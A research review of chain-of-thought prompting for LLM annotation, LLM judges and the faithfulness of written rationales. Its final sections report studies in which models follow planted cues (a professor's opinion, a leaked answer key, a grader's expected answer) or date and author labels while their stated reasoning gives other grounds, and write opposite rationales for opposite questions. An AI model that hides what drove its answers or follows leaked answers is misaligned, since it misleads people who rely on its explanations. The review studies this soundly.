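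The scores measure how much of the experts' own analysis appeared in each response, so they reflect the reasoning rather than a label. Prescribing the experts' sequence of steps helped 10 of the 12 models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o, whose score rose from 66.1% to 71.8%. But it lowered the scores of four of the seven reasoning models, including QwQ-32B (from 65.7% to 55.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (from 65.8% to 58.6%). The legal experts who read the responses found that these models sometimes misapplied the law or invented material when they had to follow the sequence. Letting each model plan its own steps worked better than the experts' sequence.

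This supports the developers' advice against giving reasoning models a detailed procedure. It is weaker evidence against ordered rules in a codebook, because the order of the rules can change which label is correct.

The same team also ran an ordinary annotation task, in which models had to extract facts from the documents into fixed JSON fields. DeepSeek-V3 got 77.4% of the fields right and GPT-4 got 77.2%. The reasoning models scored lower, with o1-mini at 76.5%, o3-mini at 74.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 70.7%. These figures cover only the fields that both the model and the reference had filled in, so they don't count omissions.

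In inductive coding, the model creates the categories itself, and there are no reference labels to compare them with. In *Auto-Coding Collaborative Dialogue from Classrooms with Open LLMs Using Zero-Short Prompting*, Sun and Liu tested three prompts, which they call "in-context", "self-prompting" and "chain-of-thought", on conversations from 38 pairs of university students solving problems together. Four open-weight models used each prompt to propose a set of collaboration skills, and human raters scored the results for qualities such as clarity and specificity.

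The abstract favours the in-context prompt. But out of 10 possible points, the human raters gave the chain-of-thought prompt the highest total for three of the four models:

| Human rating (out of 10) | In-context | Self-prompting | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 6.9 | 6.85 | 7.15 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.25 | 6.88 | 6.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.13 | 7.25 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 | 6.9 | 7.35 | 7.5 |

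The differences are small, and Sun and Liu developed each prompt in a separate series of exchanges with GPT-4o, so the prompts probably differ in more than the reasoning they ask for. The ratings also measure how well people liked the categories, which may have little to do with whether another researcher would find the same skills in the conversations. Two problems matter more to an analyst than a half-point difference in ratings: the models often failed to tag every utterance, and different models produced different categories from the same prompt.

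### Why the results conflict

Codebook detail explains much of the pattern in Çelebi and Penczynski's study, but not Dunivin's gain. Dunivin's codebook was already detailed, and GPT-4 still did better when it justified its decisions.

Newer models might need written reasoning less. GPT 5.4 gained nothing from reasoning once it had the full codebook, whereas the weaker models in the same study sometimes benefited. But other results don't fit a steady decline in the value of reasoning. GPT-4 gained more from justifications than GPT-3.5 did, and Tseng and colleagues found small losses with models released only months after Dunivin's version of GPT-4.

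It is also hard to say how much better models have become at interpretive tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki reran 18 tasks for which an earlier study had published GPT-4's results from 2023. They didn't compare reasoning with direct answering, but they used the same test items. Here are six of the tasks:

| Macro-F1 (0 to 100) | Guessing | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best of 19 language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
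| Dialect features | 3.3 | 23.2 | 59.8 |
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 17.5 | 92.5 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 26.9 | 83.9 |
| Political ideology | 33.3 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 6.4 | 31.4 |

GPT-4 scored well below chance on figurative language, which makes the improvement there look enormous. It also scored below chance on at least six other tasks. As with the StrategyQA baseline in 2022, this suggests that many of its answers were missing or unreadable. On stance and ideology, where GPT-4's answers were evidently usable, models released three years later did little or no better. Either the newer models still misunderstand these tasks, or the reference labels are too inconsistent for any model to match much more closely.

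Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a "decision model" that assigns a probability to each permitted label without generating any text, so it can't reason in writing. It scored lower than the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, with a median gap of 11.6 points, but it was typically 44 times cheaper, so researchers can use it as a low-cost baseline. The gap can't be attributed to the lack of written reasoning, because Jev may simply be a less capable model.

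The effect of reasoning could also depend on the type of code. Sprague and colleagues' findings suggest that it should help with codes that work like rules and do little for impressionistic ones. Some of Dunivin's results fit this. With separate prompts, justifications barely changed the kappa for "Collective Synecdoche", which calls for a literary judgement, but raised it by 0.16 for "Coalition Building", where the model has to identify what Du Bois did with which organisation. Yet "Out of the Mouth of Academics" gained nothing, while the almost identical code for activists gained 0.21. Other studies fit the idea even less well. Tseng and colleagues' models lost the most accuracy on legal texts with detailed guidelines, and in Çelebi and Penczynski's study, reasoning helped the most models on the intuitive task, promises.

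The number of things a model has to keep track of may be a better guide to when chain-of-thought prompting helps. In Dunivin's study, asking GPT-4 to justify its decisions raised the average kappa by 0.14 when it made all nine in one response, and by 0.09 when it made them separately. This pattern would also fit the evidence from mathematics, where direct answers get worse as the number of steps grows. But the result comes from one comparison on 111 passages, so it needs testing on other codebooks.

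The choice of reference labels can hide or exaggerate an effect. Çelebi and Penczynski scored only the items on which two annotators had independently agreed, which excluded the most contested texts. There must have been many of these for promises, because the annotators' agreement was only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Other teams discuss disagreements until they settle on a label. A model prompted to reason before answering might match labels reached through discussion better than labels two people gave on a first reading, but none of these studies tested this.

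*A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026) shows how much excluding contested texts could matter. The researchers had models and two student assistants code 1,419 survey answers about dating supporters of the other political party, using 15 codes. Both students matched the reference labels, which the researchers had settled through discussion, on 55.6% of the answers. The models were also very accurate on those answers and much less accurate on the remaining 44.4%. Suppose that reasoning raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 60% on these contested answers and changed nothing on the clear ones. Its overall accuracy would rise by 4.4 points, but a study that used only the clear answers would find no effect. Reasoning could equally lower accuracy on contested texts, and that study would miss this too.

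Hudde and Taflinger found that more advanced models were more accurate, with Claude 4.5 Opus reaching a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for the students. Adding 200 coded answers to the prompt improved nearly every model, mostly on the contested answers. The study did not compare reasoning with direct answering.

These results fit the advice of McLaren and colleagues, who suggest choosing a model first, then testing worked examples, and trying step-by-step prompts only if the results are still not good enough. They put model choice first because their six models differed by more than 0.15 in average F1. Like Dunivin, they also recommend setting aside some labelled texts for a final test.

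A few points of accuracy may not change what a study concludes. Hudde and Taflinger used the coded answers to predict how people in the same survey reacted to dating profiles of the other party's supporters. People who wrote that they were unwilling to date across party lines reacted much more negatively than those who were willing. The estimates were almost identical whether the codes came from the researchers, the students or the models, including mid-range models that were clearly less accurate. Errors would matter more if they all went in one direction. For instance, if a model that reasons is more likely to label conditional offers as empty talk, it will undercount promises in the groups where players bargain the most, even if its overall accuracy is higher.

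## Reasoning before scoring when a model acts as judge

Some analyses need a score or a comparison instead of a label. Suppose two models have both labelled "I'll put in everything if you all do" as a promise, and the researcher wants to keep the better rationale. Comparing thousands of such pairs by hand would take too long, so the researcher uses a third model. A language model that scores or compares texts is called an LLM judge.

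Scores have an order, which most labels lack. If a judge assigns equal probability to 7 and 8, 7.5 is a sensible summary, but "promise" and "empty talk" have no midpoint. The probabilities a judge assigns to different scores therefore contain useful information, much of which tends to disappear when the judge reasons before scoring.

### Three ways to ask for a judgement

- In single scoring, the judge sees one text and gives it a score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 9. Software compares the scores afterwards.
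- In paired scoring, the judge sees both texts in one prompt and scores each of them.
- In ranking, the judge sees both texts and only says which is better. With more than two texts, it puts them in order.

Judges that compare two texts often favour one position, such as the first. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, once with the texts in each order, and combine the results.

Developers use judges to evaluate models, for instance by comparing two models' responses to the same requests. They also use them in training, where the judge's preferences replace human ones. Errors probably matter more in training. A judge that favors long answers will misrank a few models in an evaluation, but a model trained on its preferences will learn to write long answers.

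### Early judges that reasoned

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic used a model's feedback to train an assistant to be harmless. The feedback model read a conversation, a written principle and two possible responses, (A) and (B), and chose one. In one version, its answer began with Kojima and colleagues' phrase, "Let's think step-by-step". The prompt also contained several handwritten examples with reasoning, so this was few-shot prompting with the zero-shot trigger phrase.

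The training used the probabilities of (A) and (B) as well as the choice itself. Once a chain of thought has argued for (A), the probability of (A) is likely to be close to 1, however close the decision was. The researchers therefore forced every probability $p$ into the range from 40% to 60%:

$$\tilde{p} = \min(0.6,\ \max(0.4,\ p))$$

Without this limit, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses. The standard formula for learning rewards from preferences suggests why. It sets the difference between the rewards of two responses to

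$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.99 implies a difference of 4.6, while 0.60 implies a difference of only 0.41. The limit greatly reduces what the assistant can gain by exaggerating whatever the feedback model preferred. It is crude, though, because it treats 0.65 the same as 0.99.

Other early systems also combined reasoning with probabilities. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text, had GPT-4 write evaluation steps for each criterion and then weighted the possible scores by their probabilities. The steps were the same for every text, so they worked more like a codebook than reasoning about a particular case. Research on RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) had a model choose between two texts, in some versions after writing its reasoning, and averaged its probabilities over both orders of the texts.

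There was little evidence that reasoning helped these judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes only preliminary support in the paper behind MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. It also cites a later comparison of many judging methods, in which reasoning sometimes hurt performance. Neither G-Eval nor the RLAIF research tested whether weighting answers by their probability worked better than taking the judge's most likely answer.

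### The most likely score and the mean

With greedy decoding, a judge returns its most likely score, which statisticians call the mode. The alternative is the mean, which weights each score $k$ by its probability $p(k)$:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\, p(k)$$

Here are invented probabilities for the two rationales about the chat message:

| | $p(5)$ | $p(6)$ | $p(7)$ | $p(8)$ | Most likely score | Mean |
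|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.30 |
| Rationale B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 | 7 | 6.35 |

Greedy decoding gives both rationales a 7, so they tie. The mean of the judge's score distribution is higher for A, because an 8 was almost as likely as a 7 for A, while much of the probability for B was on lower scores.

Ties like this are common. When Wang and colleagues had models score texts one at a time without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the text with the higher mean score was the one people preferred 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, breaking the ties this well should add 3.7 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 6.7 to Llama's. The mean's actual advantage over the most likely score was 4.0 and 7.1 points,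 so ties explain nearly all of it.

A finer scale doesn't prevent ties. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The model may give round numbers more often, as people do.

### Four judges with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically to evaluate other models' output. The models judged pairs of responses for which human preferences were known. These were the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, which cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human judges had agreed. In the reasoning condition, the prompt asked for a brief explanation before the judgement.

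The mean beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the researchers used the mean, scoring without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases, which cover four judges, two kinds of scoring and five sets of pairs. Each cell below gives accuracy on RewardBench without reasoning, then with it:

| Accuracy (%), using the mean | Single scoring | Paired scoring | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
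| GPT-4o | 88.0 → 87.4 | 87.6 → 87.1 | 90.5 → 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 → 72.7 | 76.8 → 72.1 | 68.6 → 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 → 63.8 | 71.0 → 68.1 | 59.1 → 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 → 64.6 | 70.8 → 70.5 | 48.8 → 69.7 |

The losses in single scoring are large for the three small models and negligible for GPT-4o. They also depend on how the researcher reads the score. Averaged over the four judges, reasoning lowered single-scoring performance by 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the most likely score. Someone who reads only the judge's text output would hardly notice the harm, because greedy decoding already discards most of the information that reasoning removes.

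Reasoning before scoring narrowed the judge's score distribution in every setting the researchers measured, for both GPT-4o and Llama. In single scoring on RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it.

Suppose a judge explaining rationale A has a 0.6 probability of starting with praise for the accurate quotation, then giving an 8, and a 0.4 probability of starting with a complaint that the rationale ignores the condition "if you all do", then giving a 5. If the judge scores directly and its probabilities reflect both considerations, the mean score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. If it reasons first with greedy decoding, as in these experiments, it starts with praise every time and the score is close to 8. Rationale A then ranks above a second rationale that consistently scores 7.5, which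 should have ranked higher because A's mean is only 6.8.

The same narrowing is useful in arithmetic. Wang and Zhou could pick out correct solutions by how decisively the model chose its final answer, because a decisive answer usually followed from sound steps. But judging quality requires weighing several considerations, and one chain of thought may cover only some of them.

The results in RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and programming, are more surprising. Reasoning before scoring should help most on these problems, but it lowered Llama's accuracy in single scoring from 81.9% to 70.2%. A likely cause is that the judge briefly explained a solution's merits without solving the problem itself. Wang and colleagues did not test prompts that tell the judge to work out its own answer first, but the evidence from mathematics suggests that this would work much better.

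They also tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and never averaged over several chains, though averaging might restore some of the lost spread. Their advice is hard to follow on many current reasoning models, which don't return token probabilities while they reason. Researchers using these models can instead average scores from repeated runs, at a higher cost.

### Why ranking is different

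In ranking, reasoning helped all three small judges on both collections. Prometheus gained the most, rising from 48.8% to 69.7% on RewardBench and from 33.4% to 75.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is harder for a model, so for a small judge the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information about its uncertainty.

The size of Prometheus's gain is somewhat suspect. Guessing would give 50%, so a judge at 33.4% chose the worse text about two times in three. Difficulty alone would not explain this. Probably the judge was relying on something irrelevant, or the prompt without reasoning was too unlike its training for the probabilities to mean much. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from a faulty baseline, as with StrategyQA in 2022.

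Small judges can also avoid the problem by scoring both texts in the same prompt. Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench this way without reasoning, which was better than when it ranked texts with reasoning. The two scores may serve as an intermediate step, since the judge has to assess each text separately before software compares the scores.

Having GPT-4o reason before ranking lowered its accuracy on RewardBench by 1.9 points but raised it on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3%. Wang and colleagues recommend skipping the reasoning when large models rank texts and when small models score single texts. The evidence for the second recommendation is much stronger.

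How the software combines results from the two orders can matter more than the reasoning. Suppose the judge gives rationale A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. If the software records only the verdicts, A and B tie with one win each. If it averages the probabilities first, A wins with 0.675. For Llama with reasoning and three permitted verdicts (better, equal or worse), averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Position bias had made many verdicts inconsistent, but the judge was usually more confident in the correct one.

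Intermediate steps did not help GPT-4o with longer lists either. In one condition it ranked the responses immediately, and in the other it first compared every pair in writing. The immediate rankings were more accurate on all three collections tested. On MT-Bench, they matched human preferences 86.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% after the written comparisons. However, the immediate rankings also showed the most position bias.

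### Training a judge to reason

Training a model to evaluate is not enough to make its written reasoning useful. Prometheus, which was trained for evaluation, lost more than 10 points of accuracy in single scoring when it wrote its reasoning before the score, the largest drop among the four judges.

Reinforcement learning can train the reasoning more directly. If people have marked which of two texts is better, software can check the judge's verdict against theirs and reward the judge whenever the two match.

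A reward of this kind is only as good as the labels. If someone can establish which of two answers is correct, as with a mathematical proof or a program, the judge may learn to find errors. But a label on two rationales about a conditional promise records one person's preference. The judge may then learn that person's habits, including bad ones, and the reward doesn't distinguish them from good judgment.

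General reasoning models learn from problems whose answers can be checked. If what they learn also helps them weigh evidence, they should judge better the longer they reason, even when nobody can check the verdict.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well current models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

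To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

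This filtering was necessary because, before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for strongly confident judgements after discussion. A judge rewarded for matching the first impressions would have learned from labels that another expert would contradict nearly half the time.

The experiment varied the models' hidden, built-in reasoning but had no condition without written reasoning. At every effort level, the models were prompted to write 80 to 120 words of reasoning and then give a probability. The comparison therefore measures what extra hidden reasoning adds to a short written argument.

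More reasoning seemed to help Fable 5 a lot. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. The researchers varied the effort of more than a dozen models, and no other model improved in both settings. However, there were only 92 pairs, so Fable 5's gain amounts to about 11 pairs, and random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 tests. The results are even less certain because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. With so many models tested, one could easily show such a gain by luck, though the similar rise in both settings makes luck a less convincing explanation.

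The information in the prompt mattered about as much as the effort. The rubric in this table is the set of instructions that the human researchers had received, and the examples are other proposals with the researchers' scores and comments:

| Accuracy (%) | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
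| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

The rubric raised Fable 5's accuracy by 14 points, slightly more than going from low to maximum effort did. This resembles Çelebi and Penczynski's finding that reasoning can't replace the content of a codebook. Examples helped some models and hurt others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' written justifications that the models often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

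The wording of the task also changed the models' ranking. With the standard prompt, each model had to predict a specific researcher's judgement. When the models had to give their own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, overtaking Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. Extra effort generally helped less with the second prompt.

More reasoning can't correct a judge that applies the wrong criterion. Each proposal answered a researcher's question, and the models focused on how well it did so, despite the rubric's instruction to readers not to. When both proposals answered the same question, fit to that question seemed to drive 42% of the models' justifications, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs concerned, or about three pairs per model. Fable 5 still made this mistake at maximum effort.

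Reasoning would also not settle some human disagreements, so a judge can reason flawlessly and still disagree with a person. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which careful reasoning might prevent. But they attributed another 23% to different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% to giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

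Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%. Of the models released in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 59%, but Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 48%. There were too few pairs for differences of this size to mean much, but there is little sign that progress on mathematics and programming has carried over to this kind of judgement.

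A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance to judge the proposals. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of models' best performance. It matters less for anyone who wants to know how a judge performs in an ordinary pipeline, where a few hundred words of reasoning per item is already expensive.

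## Whether the written reasoning explains the label

Experiments since 2023 show that a model can write a sensible argument that leaves out whatever changed its answer. It is therefore risky to treat the rationale stored with a label as the reason for that label. Baig and colleagues used rationales this way when they read the judges' written justifications to work out why the models preferred one research proposal to another.

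### Plausible, useful and faithful

A rationale is plausible if a reader finds that it supports the label, useful if writing it first makes the label more accurate, and faithful if it reflects what produced the label. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) credits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to Agarwal and colleagues.

For "I'll put in everything if you all do", a model could return either of these records:

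| Label | Rationale |
|---|---|
| promise | The speaker refers to a future contribution and names an amount. The others can still meet the condition this round. |
| empty talk | The speaker risks nothing unless everyone else contributes. One player who holds back cancels the offer. |

Both rationales are fluent, and someone without the codebook would probably accept either. If the model tends to choose whichever label the prompt lists first, then the order of the labels decided which record the researcher got, but that order appears in neither rationale.

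A reader who knows the codebook would reject the second record, because the third rule accepts conditions that the others can still meet. But the rules allow both arguments about "I'd probably go all in", so the reader could not tell from that rationale that anything was wrong.

GPT-4 agreed with Dunivin's reference labels more often when it justified its decisions, but that doesn't show that the justifications gave the real reasons. Researchers can measure usefulness with a set of reference labels, but faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe what produced a label. They test it by making a change and seeing how it affects the answer and the reasoning.

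### Adding a cue and looking for a mention

In a cue test, researchers add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern. The models' answers moved towards the cue, but their written reasoning gave other grounds. A labelling prompt could easily contain such a pattern by accident, for instance if all the worked examples are promises.

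Young ran a large version of the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA:

1. The model answers a question with no cue.
2. It answers the same question with a cue that points to a particular wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to that option, the case counts as influenced.
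4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning in the influenced cases and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the cue.

The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases that the cue influenced. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests the rate was higher because the cues were more explicit, the model was a later version and the definition of acknowledgement was broader.

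The definition matters a great deal. Young also classified the same cases with a second method, which searched for keywords first and had three other models vote on the unclear ones:

| Cue | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement (%) | Acknowledged, by keywords and votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
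| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The keyword method counts any mention of what the professor believes. Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. This test is stricter because a model can mention the professor and then argue independently for the same option. Both figures are defensible, so a "faithfulness rate" is hard to interpret without its definition.

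The lowest acknowledgement rate in the table may also be partly an artefact. Each condition was run only once, so an answer that changed to the cued option by chance counts as influenced, even though there was no influence for the reasoning to acknowledge. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only moved the wrong option to first place, and 186 answers changed to it. If 186 of the 650 cases in the first row were due to chance, and none of those contained an acknowledgement, the rate for the remaining cases would be about 50%. The same correction would raise the rates in the other rows by about 5 to 10 points.

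Many analysts never see the reasoning that these tests examine, because the large developers hide it. Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for keywords related to the cue in a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. In 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its reasoning contained the keywords in 93% of cases, but none of its 819 answers did.

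These figures probably exaggerate how much the models left out. The models were prompted to select one option, so they had little reason to discuss the cue in a short answer. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which may appear in long reasoning even when it doesn't mention the cue. Still, a model's explanation can clearly omit parts of the hidden reasoning that preceded it.

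### Judges that never mention the cue

Multiple-choice science questions are a long way from deciding what a player meant. The closest tests to interpretive work use LLM judges. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each prompt said that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and a second run swapped the dates:

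| First text chosen (%) | Marked as new | Marked as old |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 72 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 58 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77 | 73 |

Labels about the author also had an effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when the prompt attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and in 44% when the labels were swapped. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be noise with 100 pairs. The models' stated reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a date or an author.

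A date isn't always irrelevant, since a more recent answer to a factual question may be more likely to be correct. But a judge that relied on the date for this reason should have mentioned it. A more serious limitation is that the required JSON put the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting a reason written after the label, but weaker evidence about reasoning written before it.

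In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries, one from a language model and one from older software, with true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. They also examined the explanations in pairs of runs where the judge reached the same verdict with and without the swapped labels. If the explanation changes while the texts and the verdict stay the same, the judge is adapting its argument to the label. The researchers report that the labels substantially affected both rankings and explanations.

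Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. The software locks these notes, and the judge must then score the summaries from the notes alone. They found that this made the results much less sensitive to labels. A version for the chat messages could use one call to record the evidence for each rule and a second that sees only those notes. But a cue visible in the first call could still affect which words the model quotes, so it's better to remove player names and other irrelevant details from the prompt.

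### Cutting the reasoning short

A rationale also can't explain a label that never depended on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model, eight multiple-choice tasks and the original trigger phrase, "Let's think step by step". They generated 100 chains of thought for each question, cut each one after every sentence (and before the first), and asked the model for its answer at each point.

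Let $a_m$ be the answer after the first $m$ of $n$ sentences. Their measure is roughly the average probability that a shortened chain gives a different answer from the full one:

$$D \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{n-1} P(a_m \neq a_n)$$

A value near 0 means that the model would have given the same answer with little or none of the reasoning.

In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, the original model clearly used the written steps. The problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. When the mistaken sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

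Five of the eight tasks show the range of results:

| Task | $D$, shortened | $D$, with a mistake | Accuracy (%), direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

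On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected. Even if reasoning doesn't raise accuracy on the chat messages, then, it may still affect the labels.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no content. This did not improve accuracy on any task. Rewording the reasoning made little difference. For this model, then, the benefit came from the content of the reasoning. Kurtulush's experiments did not settle whether it did.

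Neither result of the truncation test settles whether the written reasoning explains the label. If the answer stays the same, the label didn't depend on the written steps, but they may still correctly describe how the network reached it. If the answer changes, the label depends on the text, but the test doesn't show why the model wrote that text. For instance, if the reasoning opens with "The player commits to a contribution", that sentence practically determines the label, so the rationale would pass the test even if the player's nickname had led the model to open that way.

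On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's. In tests with addition problems, models also depended less on their reasoning when the sums were easier. The likely explanation is that a model depends little on the steps when it can get the answer without them. This should still hold for newer models, although the models tested are old and were not trained as reasoning models. Rationales that strong models write for easy labels are therefore the most likely to have had no effect on the label.

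### Opposite questions with the same answer

Cue tests use artificial prompts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions, with nothing added to mislead the model. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A, so that exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes". They prompted the model to reason step by step and then answer yes or no.

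One pair of questions asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, typically on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Yet it also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, the rationale was that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense. Either rationale would look reasonable to someone who saw only one of the questions.

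The researchers flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question. By this strict standard, they flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose slightly because its output began to include made-up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

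Some of these contradictions may arise because a change in wording leads a model to recall different facts, in which case each rationale would accurately report the facts behind its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they also partly detected the lean towards "yes" or "no" inside the model before it wrote any reasoning. This suggests that at least some of the arguments came after the conclusion.

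A researcher can easily run the same test on labels by asking in one call whether "I'd probably go all in" is a promise and in another whether it is empty talk, with the same codebook in both prompts. If the model answers "yes" both times and gives a convincing rationale for each, the form of the question is deciding the label, and neither rationale does much to explain it.

### When a rationale is only incomplete

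Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests count an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A network combines many influences in parallel, and a few sentences can't list them all. A rationale that mentions the amount and the condition but not the order of the labels might still be accurate about the two factors it mentions.

They first repeated the cue test on three small models, and at least 80% of the influenced cases failed it. They then replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. So some chains of thought affected the answer even though they never mentioned the cue. They also found that such reasoning can carry part of the cue's influence, for example by arguing for the cued option.

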